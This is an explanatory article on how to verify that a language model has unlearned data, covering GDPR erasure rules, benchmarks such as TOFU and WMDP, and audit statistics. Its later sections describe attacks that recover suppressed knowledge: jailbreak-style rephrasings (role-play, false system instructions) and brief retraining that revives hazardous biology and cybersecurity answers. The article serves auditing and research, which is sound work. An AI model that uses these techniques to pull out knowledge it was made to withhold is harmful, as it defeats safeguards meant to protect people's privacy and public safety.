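# How to verify that an AI model has unlearned something: planted facts and blind tests

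## What a developer claims when it says a model has unlearned something

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds some chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. The field began with privacy, and *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) traces its motivation to the "right to be forgotten", which lets people in the EU ask an organisation to erase data about them. Researchers and companies have since proposed unlearning for other material, chiefly copyrighted works and technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. In each case the developer makes a claim about the inside of its model, and someone outside the company has to decide whether to believe it.

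*Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports that AI developers tell musicians "we can always take it back out later". Suppose a songwriter accepts that, changes her mind a year later, and gets a letter saying that the model has unlearned her songs. The letter could mean that the company deleted the recordings from its servers, promised to leave them out of its next model, put a filter in front of the current model, altered the model itself, or discarded it and trained a new one. Chris Castle, a music-policy writer whom Houghton quotes, warns creators not to take a promise about future training as proof that an existing model has forgotten anything.

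### Where a model keeps what it learned

A language model is a neural network: a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed recipe that combines them with some input text and gives a probability for each possible next word. Training sets the weights. The software takes a passage from the training data, compares the model's prediction with the word that really comes next, and shifts the weights a little in whichever direction would have made that word more probable. Write w for the weights, x for the passage and ℓ for the loss, a number that is high when the prediction is bad. One step of training is then

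w_new = w_old − η · ∇ℓ(x; w_old)

where ∇ℓ lists how the loss changes with each weight, and η is a small step size. A large model goes through this step an enormous number of times.

Training on the passage slightly shifts a great many numbers in the model, and these shifts mix with those from everything else it trains on. No step stores a separate copy of the passage. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, writes in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights. It means that the numbers look nothing like the original records, but people may still be able to extract the original information from them.

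A trained model does not look anything up in its training data when it answers, so deleting a file from that data does not change the model. A company could wipe every disk that holds the songwriter's recordings, and the model would behave exactly as before. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, makes the same distinction for face recognition, where deleting a user's stored photographs does not remove their influence on the model.

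Subtracting the passage's own shift does not work either, at least not exactly, because every update depends on the updates before it, as Shrishak (2025) explains in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report for the EDPB. As the formula shows, the software calculates the next passage's shift using weights that already contain the shift from this one, so by the end of training the effect of a single song has spread into every later step. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so two runs on identical data give different weights, and there is no single set of "correct" weights for a developer to go back to.

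### Exact and approximate unlearning

The obvious remedy is to train a new model without the data. Shrishak calls this the method that implements the right to erasure effectively. The forget set is the data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. A retain-only model is one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Exact unlearning means producing a retain-only model or something equivalent to one.

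"Equivalent" needs care, because of the chance element. Xue and colleagues define it through probability distributions. Let A be the training procedure with all its random choices, D the full training data, D_f the forget set, and D_r what is left when D_f comes out of D. Training on D_r could produce many different models, some more likely than others, and A(D_r) stands for that whole spread. An unlearning procedure is exact if the model w′ that it produces follows the same spread:

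w′ ~ A(D_r)

If that holds, nobody who examines w′ can do better than guess whether it came from unlearning or from training from scratch. w′ then contains nothing about the forget set beyond what a model would learn from the retain set alone.

Retraining is sensible for a small model but very expensive for a large one, and the developer has to pay for it again with each batch of requests. Some developers can cut the cost by planning ahead. In a scheme called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the developer splits the data into shards, trains one model per shard and combines their outputs. If there are twenty equal shards and a song appears in only one, the developer has to retrain only one of the twenty models, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. But the developer has to have built the system this way before the request arrives, and a large language model is normally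 a single network trained on all the data.

Approximate unlearning aims to produce something close to a retain-only model with far less computation than retraining. Xue and colleagues distinguish closeness in the weights from closeness in behaviour on inputs related to the forget set. A few methods have a mathematical bound, ε, on how well anyone could distinguish the result from a model that never saw the data. Many do not, and Shrishak concludes that approximate unlearning lacks strong guarantees. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, add a looser category, heuristic unlearning, in which the developer wants a model that declines to generate the forget-set content but does not aim for a retain-only model. Much of the work on hazardous knowledge is in this category.

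Unlearning methods fall into a few families. The most direct one reverses training on the forget set by raising the loss there, usually while training normally on the retain set to limit damage elsewhere. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts the technique developers use to teach a model which of two answers people prefer. It uses only the rejected answer, with forget-set text in that role, and pushes less hard as the model becomes less likely to produce that text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes text. It pushes them in a random direction on forget-set topics and keeps them near their old values on other text.

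The easiest approach is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as an order not to discuss a certain book. Feng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this does not make the model unlearn the information, which is unsurprising because the weights stay the same.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The model has unlearned your songs" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | What makes it true | What would refute it |
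|---|---|---|
| The data's influence is gone | Training without the data could have produced this model | A trace of the data that retain-only models do not show |
| The knowledge is gone | The weights no longer hold the information, whatever its source | Someone recovers it without having supplied it |
| The model does not produce it | Ordinary questions never bring it out | One ordinary question that does |
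| Nobody can readily extract it | A skilled person fails, given stated tools, time and access | A success within those limits |

Three of these claims are about information, and the stronger ones imply the weaker ones. If the knowledge is gone, nobody can extract it, and if nobody can extract it, ordinary questions will not bring it out. Neither implication holds in reverse. *Removal* means that the information is no longer in the weights, while *suppression* means that it is still there but harder to get out. The claim about influence is separate from these three, as an invented case shows.

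Ilse Marek once wrote on her blog that she lives in Visby, and she now wants a developer to remove that fact from its model. The developer uses the most thorough method, exact unlearning, which means taking the blog out of the training data and training again from scratch. This removes the blog's influence by definition. But the remaining data, called the retain set, still includes a wedding notice that names Ilse and her husband, and a running-club page that gives his home town. When asked where Ilse lives, the new model may well answer "probably Visby". The developer's claim to have removed the blog's influence would then be true, but a claim that the model no longer knows where she lives would be false.

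Perhaps the developer should also have included the wedding notice in the forget set, but the running-club page is about somebody else, who has made no request. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft released for public consultation in July, lists among the risks of training on scraped data that a model could infer things about a person by combining data about her with data about other people. No method of unlearning a *document* prevents this. Somebody has to decide whether the request was about a document or a fact, and an auditor who does not know which cannot say what would count as a pass.

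Suppose the developer skips the retraining and instead adds an instruction never to give out Ilse's address. Ordinary users get a refusal, so the output claim holds. But the weights have not changed, so anyone who can run the model without the instruction still gets the address.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. A developer might completely remove the address from the weights while the blog's three hundred posts on piano teaching still shape how the model writes about scales. Ilse, who cares about her privacy, has little reason to mind, but the songwriter would mind very much. Her complaint is that the company profited from her work, and a model that can no longer recite her lyrics may still benefit from having been trained on them.

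Methods that change the weights can also suppress knowledge without removing it. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues on a model that had been made to "forget" hazardous biology using RMU. On multiple-choice questions with four options each, the model scored 64.4% before unlearning and 29.9% afterwards, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The experimenters then trained it briefly on just five samples from the retain set, which is material outside the knowledge it was meant to lose. Its score rose to 62.4%, recovering about 94% of the lost accuracy. Feng and colleagues read this as a sign of fairly weak unlearning, but they also show that tests of this type can add knowledge to a model, so a higher score doesn't always prove that the knowledge was still there.

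### Who needs the claim checked

In Europe the main duty comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure. It binds "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) sets out six grounds on which a person can invoke the right, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and five exceptions, including freedom of expression and certain kinds of research. A controller that violates people's rights under the regulation can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

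That report came out of a joint exercise in which 32 authorities examined how erasure works in practice and 764 controllers answered a questionnaire. Some controllers had answered erasure requests by masking part of the data or replacing names with codes, and the EDPB states that this does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. It also recommends, in a passage about back-up copies, that controllers verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it. The board does not extend the point to AI models, but an output filter on a model that holds someone's address is much like a mask over a database field, and a developer who called the filter "erasure" would have to explain why it qualifies.

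The French data protection authority, the CNIL, thinks Article 17 can apply to a model's weights. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, it says people must be able to exercise their rights on both the training data and the model, unless the model counts as anonymous. It concedes that doing this on a model raises "particular and unprecedented difficulties" and asks for realistic and proportionate solutions.

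In Opinion 28/2024, written at the request of the Irish authority, the EDPB explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. For every person concerned, it must be insignificantly likely that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model. The EDPB observes that suppression measures applied to a model's outputs may make queries less revealing without affecting the risk of direct extraction.

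According to two further passages, asserting that a model is anonymous is not enough, and a model's success against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The developer bears the burden of proof, so if an authority cannot confirm from the developer's documentation that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

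This standard only partly matches unlearning, however. It covers everyone in the training data, so a model that has forgotten Ilse perfectly still fails if it reveals her neighbour's personal data. It also allows leftover influence, as long as nobody can extract personal data by reasonable means. In the table's terms it is an extraction claim, and the board gives no number for "insignificant". Shrishak, by contrast, writes that erasure involves deleting both the data and its influence on the trained model. A developer could meet the EDPB's anonymity test without meeting Shrishak's description, or the other way round.

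Authorities can also do more than require the erasure of one person's data. Under the opinion, a European authority that finds unlawful training may fine the developer or order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model itself. When judging whether an order to erase the model is proportionate, the authority may consider whether the developer could retrain it instead. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has already required companies to destroy models. Its 2021 order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, covered face recognition models built from users' pictures. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, covered algorithms built on children's data. Destroying a model is crude, but an auditor then only has to establish that the model is gone and no copy survives, rather than determine what it still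 holds.

When a developer claims to have removed hazardous knowledge, the claim tends to appear in its own account of its safety measures and is not a response to an individual's request. Government bodies also take an interest. For example, several of Feng's co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. The aim is to keep a determined person from getting useful help from the model. Removing the influence of any one textbook does little to achieve this, since the same facts appear in many other places. If the developer publishes the weights, that person can retrain the model, so suppression that a little training undoes will not give much protection.

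### Whether any authority has accepted unlearning

As of December 2026, no European data protection authority appears to have accepted unlearning as compliance with Article 17 or set a test for it. The EDPB has come close to addressing the subject several times in its documents but has not done so.

Opinion 28/2024 mentions unlearning only as an example. It suggests that developers could let people report cases where a model has memorised their data, so that the developers can reproduce the problem and assess "relevant unlearning techniques". It later mentions techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". Both items are on a list of optional safeguards that may help a developer justify its use of personal data. The opinion does not rule that a developer who applies them has erased any data. Shrishak's report is far more technical and clearly favours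 retraining, but it dates from March 2024 and does not represent the board's official position.

In its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB writes that, with current technology, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. A law firm's summary of the draft, Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, mentions unlearning as one of several safeguards for developers who have accidentally scraped sensitive data, along with promptly deleting the data and monitoring outputs.

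On the same day the board adopted a second draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which does contain a test. Under this test, a dataset is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record in it, link that record to other data, or infer facts about the person from it. The draft doesn't establish this as a standard for unlearning, because the EDPB expressly declines to interpret the legal provisions that require erasure of the original data, of which Article 17 is the obvious example.

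The closest thing to an official tool for checking unlearning is French. A provider may argue that its protective measures take its AI system outside the GDPR, even though the model inside is not anonymous. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* says that provider must document its analysis and include the results of re-identification attacks on the system. To make such testing easier, the CNIL and three partners, including the national cybersecurity agency, launched a project in June 2025 to build a shared auditing tool, announced in the CNIL's *PANAME* (2025). The tool is a software library that tries to extract personal data from a model or re-identify the people the data describes. It tests privacy in general, so a developer could use it to look for one person's data after unlearning. It was still unfinished in March 2026, when the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation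 d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited outside organisations to try it.

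## Asking the model: benchmarks and adversarial questions

The simplest way to check whether a model has unlearned a fact is to ask about it. If a developer claims that ordinary questions no longer bring out Ilse Marek's address, an auditor can ask where she lives, and the answer "Visby" refutes the claim. The answer "I don't know" proves far less, because the model may have lost the fact, been trained to decline the question, or never learned where she lived.

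Researchers compare unlearning methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed scoring method. Three benchmarks from 2024, TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, shaped much of the later work. An auditor can learn the most from TOFU, because its designers knew exactly what they had taught the model.

### Two hundred invented authors

For *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. In a first trial, the researchers let GPT-4 choose the details freely. Most of the authors were born in the 1970s, very often in August, and wrote books with "whispers" or "shadows" in the title. A model could guess such predictable facts without having seen them, so for the final version the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' jobs in advance.

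The test then runs as follows.

1. Take an existing language model and fine-tune it on all 4,000 pairs, which means training it a little further on that material.
2. Choose a forget set of 1, 5 or 10 per cent. That is 2, 10 or 20 authors, and so 40, 200 or 400 questions.
3. Apply an unlearning method to the fine-tuned model.
4. Take a fresh copy of the original model and fine-tune it on the remaining authors only. This is the retain-only model.
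5. Put the forget-set questions to both models and compare the results.

Step 4 is cheap because the authors come in during fine-tuning, so nobody has to repeat the original training.

Comparing the wording of answers is a poor test. One common score, ROUGE, measures how much of the correct answer's wording reappears in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.98 after fine-tuning on the invented authors, but it had scored 0.36 before, when it had no information about them. The correct answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, so a model can score about a third of the maximum by repeating the question and making up the rest.

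### Truth ratio and forget quality

Maini and colleagues therefore look at the probabilities inside the model. For each question q they have a reworded version of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same sentence pattern. The truth ratio is

R = (average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length)) ÷ P(right answer | q)^(1/length)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, and the power 1/length stops long answers from looking improbable just because they have more words. They use a reworded right answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on.

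One of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, and in one of the wrong answers her genre is romance. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the right answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.60 and the five wrong ones 0.12 on average. Then R = 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 0.2, and the right answer scores well above the wrong ones. If unlearning changes the two figures to 0.30 and 0.27, R rises to 0.9, and the right answer scores only slightly above the average wrong one.

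A single ratio means little, since a model that never met Montenegro may lean towards the right answer by luck. So the benchmark collects the ratios for every forget-set question, once from the unlearned model and once from the retain-only model, and compares the two collections with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible value of R, the test counts what share of each model's ratios lie below it. D is the widest gap between the two shares. With n questions put to each model, the p-value is roughly

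p ≈ 2 · e^(−nD²)

and TOFU calls this p-value the *forget quality*. It estimates how often a gap as wide as D would turn up by luck if the two models really had the same spread of ratios. A low p-value means that the unlearned model is visibly different from one that never saw the data. By convention, 0.05 is the pass mark.

Say there are 40 questions, and the gap is widest at R = 0.6. The unlearned model has 22 ratios below that value and the retain-only model has 12. Then D = 10/40 = 0.25 and p ≈ 2 · e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.16. The unlearned model passes, even though it favours the truth on ten more questions than the retain-only model does.

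With 400 questions and the gap still at 0.25, the p-value drops to about 0.00000000003, a clear failure. The models differ no more than before, but having ten times as many questions makes the same gap easier to detect. At the 0.05 level, a gap of up to about 0.30 passes with 40 questions, and a gap of up to about 0.10 passes with 400. A high forget quality therefore means that the test detected no difference, which doesn't show that there is none. To show that, an auditor would have to set the largest tolerable gap beforehand and ask enough questions to rule out anything larger.

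The test can also fail a model that never trained on the invented authors, as Maini and colleagues found when they ran it on the original Llama-2-7B. The model's p-value was 0.165 on 40 questions but 0.003 on 400, well under the pass mark. Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles the retain-only model, which had learned the style of TOFU answers from the other 180 authors. The original model had not, which is probably why it failed.

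The opposite error is a greater concern in the benchmark's design. A model that produces word salad may assign equally low probability to right and wrong answers, and so match the retain-only model's ratios. The benchmark therefore includes a second score, model utility, which combines nine measurements on other material: the authors the model should remember, real authors, and general knowledge. The score is a harmonic mean, so one very low measurement greatly lowers the whole score.

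None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 reached 0.05 on the 40-question set. Some did on the larger sets, but the models became unusable. One model, asked about an author's future plans, ended its answer with "running running running".

### Hazardous knowledge, news and books

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, none based on invented facts. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes the score as a stand-in for harmful knowledge and capabilities. The benchmark comes with texts on biology and cybersecurity for the model to forget and other texts for it to retain.

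Models picked up this knowledge in their original training, from sources nobody has fully listed, so there is no retain-only model to compare with. Scores are usually compared with the 25% expected from guessing instead. The multiple-choice format also makes the test easy to pass for the wrong reason, because a model can get worse at picking the correct letter while still recognising the right answer.

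*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reported that most of the unlearning methods tested on the cybersecurity questions appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25% when they had to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. On the questions that a model had answered correctly before unlearning, 14 of the 23 still gave the right text the highest probability more than half the time. Guessing would pick the right text about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more if the wrong options are easy to spot.

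The researchers also found that, in a few of the models, resetting several dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some suppressed answers rank first again. That would be unlikely if the knowledge had been removed, but an auditor can only try this with access to the weights from both before and after unlearning.

MUSE is closer to the songwriter's complaint. It uses news articles and copyrighted books, which researchers first train into a model and then try to remove. Its three separate goals are that the model should not recite the text, answer questions about its content, or reveal that the text was in its training data. It tests the last goal with membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data.

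### Which scores can be trusted

By 2025 dozens of scores were in use, with little agreement on which to trust. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) brought the three benchmarks into one software framework and then tested the scores. They trained 30 small models on the TOFU facts in varied formats and 30 on similar material without those facts, because a good score should separate the two groups.

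They measured the separation with AUC, the probability that the score indicates more knowledge in a randomly chosen model that saw the facts than in a randomly chosen one that did not. AUC is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for random guessing. They also rounded the weights of about 400 unlearned models to a coarser format, as developers often do to save memory. Rounding cannot teach a model anything, so if a score shows the knowledge missing before rounding but present afterwards, the first result was wrong.

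| Score | What it measures | AUC | Stability under rounding (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | Preference for right over wrong answers | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Membership inference (Min-K version) | Signs that the text was in the training data | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Extraction strength | How little of an answer the model needs before it completes the rest exactly | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| ROUGE, jailbreak question | Shared wording when the question tries to get round a refusal | 0.83 | 0.85 |
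| ROUGE, plain question | Shared wording when the question is ordinary | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Extraction strength performed best overall. Truth ratio separated the two groups best, but did poorly when Dorna and colleagues retrained the models on the forgotten facts. Membership inference scores very well until the weights are rounded, so Dorna and colleagues caution against relying on it alone.

The last two rows matter most for anyone who plans to question a model. With plain questions scored by ROUGE, the model that had never been trained on the facts scored higher than the one that had in about one pair in five. Using a jailbreak question reduced this error only slightly. All the models had about a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the figures may differ for larger ones. But the figures come from a comparison with models known not to hold the facts, which few tests of unlearning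 include.

Dorna and colleagues tested the truth ratio but not the p-value that TOFU computes from it. The p-value requires a retain-only model, and they call such models impractical even for tuning an unlearning method. A developer who had one could release it instead of using unlearning.

They also found that a method can make a model forget too much. On their scale of forgetting, where a higher number means less knowledge, the retain-only model scored 0.31. A model trained with gradient difference, which reverses training on the forget set, scored 0.97. A gap this large reveals that somebody tried to remove the facts, because even a model that never trained on them does much better.

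### Questions designed to get past a refusal

All the scores in the original TOFU benchmark come from plain questions, but someone determined to get the information will try others. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates that search. One language model rewrites a question, the unlearned model answers it, and a third model judges how much the answer reveals. The most successful rewrites become the starting point for the next round. On 400 TOFU questions, plain wording extracted at most 4.75% of the hidden answers from any of seven unlearned models, while the automated search extracted between 8.25% and 60%.

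The search had up to 4,220 attempts at each question, though, and one success was enough. If a judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in a thousand as a leak, 4,220 independent attempts would produce at least one false leak for about 98% of questions. Real attempts are not independent, so this overstates the problem, but a search that stops at the first success needs a very reliable judge. The model that rewrites the questions also sees the hidden answer, so it can put part of the answer into the question.

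*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, is the most detailed recent study of this kind. It used a similar set-up, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on all 200 TOFU authors and then applying six unlearning methods. Two of the methods leave the weights unchanged. One adds learned numbers to the prompt to steer the model, and the other adds worked examples with a wrong answer to the question. The other four change the weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and AltPO, which also rewards the model for giving a plausible alternative answer.

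The two prompt-based methods scored 0.27 and 0.41 for forget quality on 40 questions, but only about 0.001 and 0.006 on 400. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these methods break down as the forget set grows. But the number of questions grows with it. Solving the p-value formula for the gap, D, gives about 0.22 on 40 questions and 0.14 on 400 for the method with learned numbers, and about 0.20 and 0.12 for the one with worked examples. By this measure, both methods were closer to the retain-only model on the larger set. Their scores fell because the test had more power to detect a difference with 400 questions.

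Gupta and colleagues then questioned only the four models with altered weights, using the 40 questions about two authors. A separate language model rephrased each question in eight styles, and rewrote it if the first attempt failed. The styles included role-play, claims of authority, false system instructions, hypothetical scenarios, multiple choice and text for the model to complete. This produced 320 answers per method and 1,280 in total. A judge model gave each answer a leakage score from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

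| Method | Forget quality, 40 questions | Answers counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

For comparison, Gupta and colleagues give 87.5% for the "unprotected base model". By these figures, unlearning barely helped, since a model with a nearly perfect forget quality of 0.999 still revealed supposedly forgotten information three times out of four.

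The tricks seem to account for little of the leakage. One of the eight styles, "direct", does little more than ask the question and request a full factual answer, yet it produced leaks 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. False system instructions produced them only slightly more often, at 85% to 90%. Multiple choice had the lowest rate, at 45% to 70%.

Of 1,116 answers to plain questions in seven other languages, only 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. This does not show that translation protects the secret, and Gupta and colleagues warn that the figure is not directly equivalent to the 72.8%. For the translated questions, they counted a leak when the ROUGE score was above 0.3 instead of using the judge. German answers passed that mark 10% of the time, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese answers never did. Correct answers in another script would produce this pattern if the scoring software compared them with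 an English reference, and Gupta and colleagues do not mention translating the answers back.

### How good was the judge?

To check the judge, one of the researchers scored ten of the answers without knowing which method or style had produced them or how the judge had scored them. The researcher's scores matched the judge's on seven. The ten were chosen to cover a range of cases, so this result doesn't estimate the judge's overall error rate.

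In the first disagreement, the model had to name the jobs of an author's parents, who were a florist and a game developer. It answered an architect and a journalist, and the judge gave it 0.739. The judge gave a lower score, 0.629, to another answer that reproduced a 27-word sentence from the training data almost verbatim. In the second, the model invented a career in computer programming for a novelist and scored 0.213, just enough to count as a leak. A similar invention about the same novelist scored 0.189 and did not count. In the third, the model revealed the true answer but scored 0.190, so the judge did not count it as a leak.

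Some entirely false answers therefore score right around the 0.2 threshold. Gupta and colleagues point out that the judge's scores follow ROUGE closely across all 1,280 answers, with a correlation of 0.924. But a model that was never trained on data about an author can still get a fair ROUGE score on TOFU by repeating the question, so a judge that tracks ROUGE may well give such answers credit too.

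### The model nobody questioned

One can find out by putting the same questions to a model that never saw the facts and counting how many "leaks" the judge finds. Gupta and colleagues report no such control. It would have taken little extra work, because measuring forget quality already requires a retain-only model for the same 40 questions.

It isn't entirely clear from the paper which model produced the 87.5%. The "unprotected base model" is presumably the one trained on all 200 authors before any unlearning, but elsewhere Gupta and colleagues use "base language model" for Llama before it saw TOFU. If they meant that model here, 87.5% would be the rate of false leaks, and the unlearned models would appear to leak less than a model with nothing to leak. This is probably just loose wording.

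On the ordinary reading, we can't tell from the published figures how much unlearning removed, because that depends on how often the judge would flag answers from a model that never saw the facts. If it would flag 10%, the fully trained model is 77.5 points above that baseline and the NPO model is 62.8 points above it, so unlearning removed about a fifth of the difference. If it would flag 60%, the gaps are 27.5 and 12.8 points, and unlearning removed more than half.

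A high rate of false leaks is plausible because some TOFU questions are easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues' main example of a recovered secret is that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Their check also includes a question about the same author's gender. A model with no training on TOFU could guess both answers correctly from the name alone.

The NPO model did not guess its 27-word sentence about how a novelist's parents shaped his style, and the AltPO model probably did not guess that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt. Both models still held at least some of what they were supposed to have forgotten, whatever the true leak rate is. For an auditor who can only ask questions, one long answer that could not have been guessed is better evidence than a percentage with no control to compare it with.

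## Retraining the model to see whether the knowledge comes back

An auditor who has a copy of the model's weights can train the model a little further and then question it again. Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn the home towns of a thousand people, including Ilse Marek, and it now answers "I don't know" about every one. The auditor trains it on the correct towns of eight hundred of them, leaving Ilse out. If the model then correctly answers "Visby" for Ilse, it is unlikely to have learned this from the other eight hundred towns. The unlearning probably only suppressed the fact and left it in the weights.

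This relearning test relies on how suppression usually works. An unlearning method trains on the whole forget set, and a single change that blocks the topic can lower the model's score on every fact in it. Retraining on some of the facts undoes that change, so the others come back too. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) saw something like this inside a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Unlearning mostly shifted the model's internal activity along a few directions shared by many texts, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the shift along those directions.

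In an early demonstration from 2024, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues described relearning as "jogging the memory" of an unlearned model. In another that year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues retrained an RMU model on five unrelated examples, and it recovered most of its lost biology score. Unrelated data restored nothing in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), but retraining on one of two hazardous subjects, biology and cybersecurity, also restored forgotten knowledge of the other. This suggests the weights still held that knowledge, since biology texts do not teach cybersecurity.

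### Why a step count means little on its own

Relearning tests often report how many training steps or examples the unlearned model needs to regain its old score. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this number has no reliable baseline. Regaining the score in 200 steps could be fast or slow, depending on how long a model without the knowledge would take to learn it.

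Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They trained it to 91.7% accuracy on a task where guessing gives about 50%, then unlearned the task until accuracy fell to 53.4%. The unlearned model needed 252 steps on average to recover, while a copy that had never trained on the task needed only 75. The comparison is imperfect because this copy was also worse at the material both models were meant to retain. But an auditor who saw only the 252 steps might have taken them as a sign of thorough forgetting, even though a model that had never learned the task needed fewer.

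Rosati and colleagues then rewrote the weights of one unlearned model in a form that gives the same output for every input. Recovering the knowledge took 25 training steps instead of 280, although the model held the same information. A training step changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the loss, and this effect depends on how the weights are expressed.

A developer can also aim directly for slow recovery, which is the stated goal of *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), a paper mostly about image models. A method like this could do well on a test of recovery speed by making the model slow to learn in general.

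### A definition of removal, and a way to test it

Deeb and Roger get round the problem by using facts that nobody can guess from one another. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the year in which the World Health Organization began, and suppose the only candidates are 1948, which is correct, and 1949. Imagine that history could have gone either way and that the training data would have reported whichever year was true. An unlearning method has removed the fact if the weights it leaves behind do not depend on which year that was. They can still vary by chance from one training run to the next. In symbols,

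I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With two equally likely answers, it ranges from 0 bits, when even a perfect analyst with full access to the weights could only guess, to 1 bit, when the weights determine the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, because only one history happened and it produced one set of weights. The definition also works only for answers that people can't work out from other information. Ilse's home town would not qualify as long as the wedding notice and the running-club page stay in the training data.

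Deeb and Roger therefore estimate it with a test:

1. Choose facts that the model knows, none of which helps anyone guess another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Divide them at random into a training part, T, and a validation part, V.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T.
5. Question it about V.

The facts in T carry no information about those in V, so a model that has lost V should do no better than guess on it, however long the auditor trains the model on T. Chance accuracy therefore gives the auditor a baseline, which a step count does not. The test works only if the facts are independent, because retraining can otherwise teach the model the answers, as Feng and colleagues found with TOFU's invented people.

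### The recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

Both models get the same retraining, so any general improvement at answering multiple-choice questions raises both scores. Say V has 157 questions with four options each. After retraining on T, the original model answers 118 correctly and the unlearned model 104. The recovery rate is 104 ÷ 118, or 88%.

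The ratio doesn't fall to zero when the knowledge is gone, because a model that guesses will still get about 39 of the 157 questions right, which gives a recovery rate of 33%. Subtracting those 39 from both counts gives (104 − 39) ÷ (118 − 39), or 82%, which better estimates the share of the knowledge that came back. Deeb and Roger report the simpler ratio, so their figures should be compared with the rate that guessing would produce.

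### Knowledge from pretraining comes back

For the main experiments, Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and divided each set of facts into five groups of 157. Four groups (628 facts) formed T, and the fifth formed V. They ran each test twice, with a different choice of V each time, which keeps the sampling error within about 5.5 percentage points.

The researchers tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers. They set the strength of each so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions.

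Three of the four fact sets contained things the model had learned in pretraining, its long initial training on general text. One set gave the years of twentieth-century events, and another came from exam questions in unrelated subjects. The third was a version of WMDP without near-duplicates or questions that test a skill. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets.

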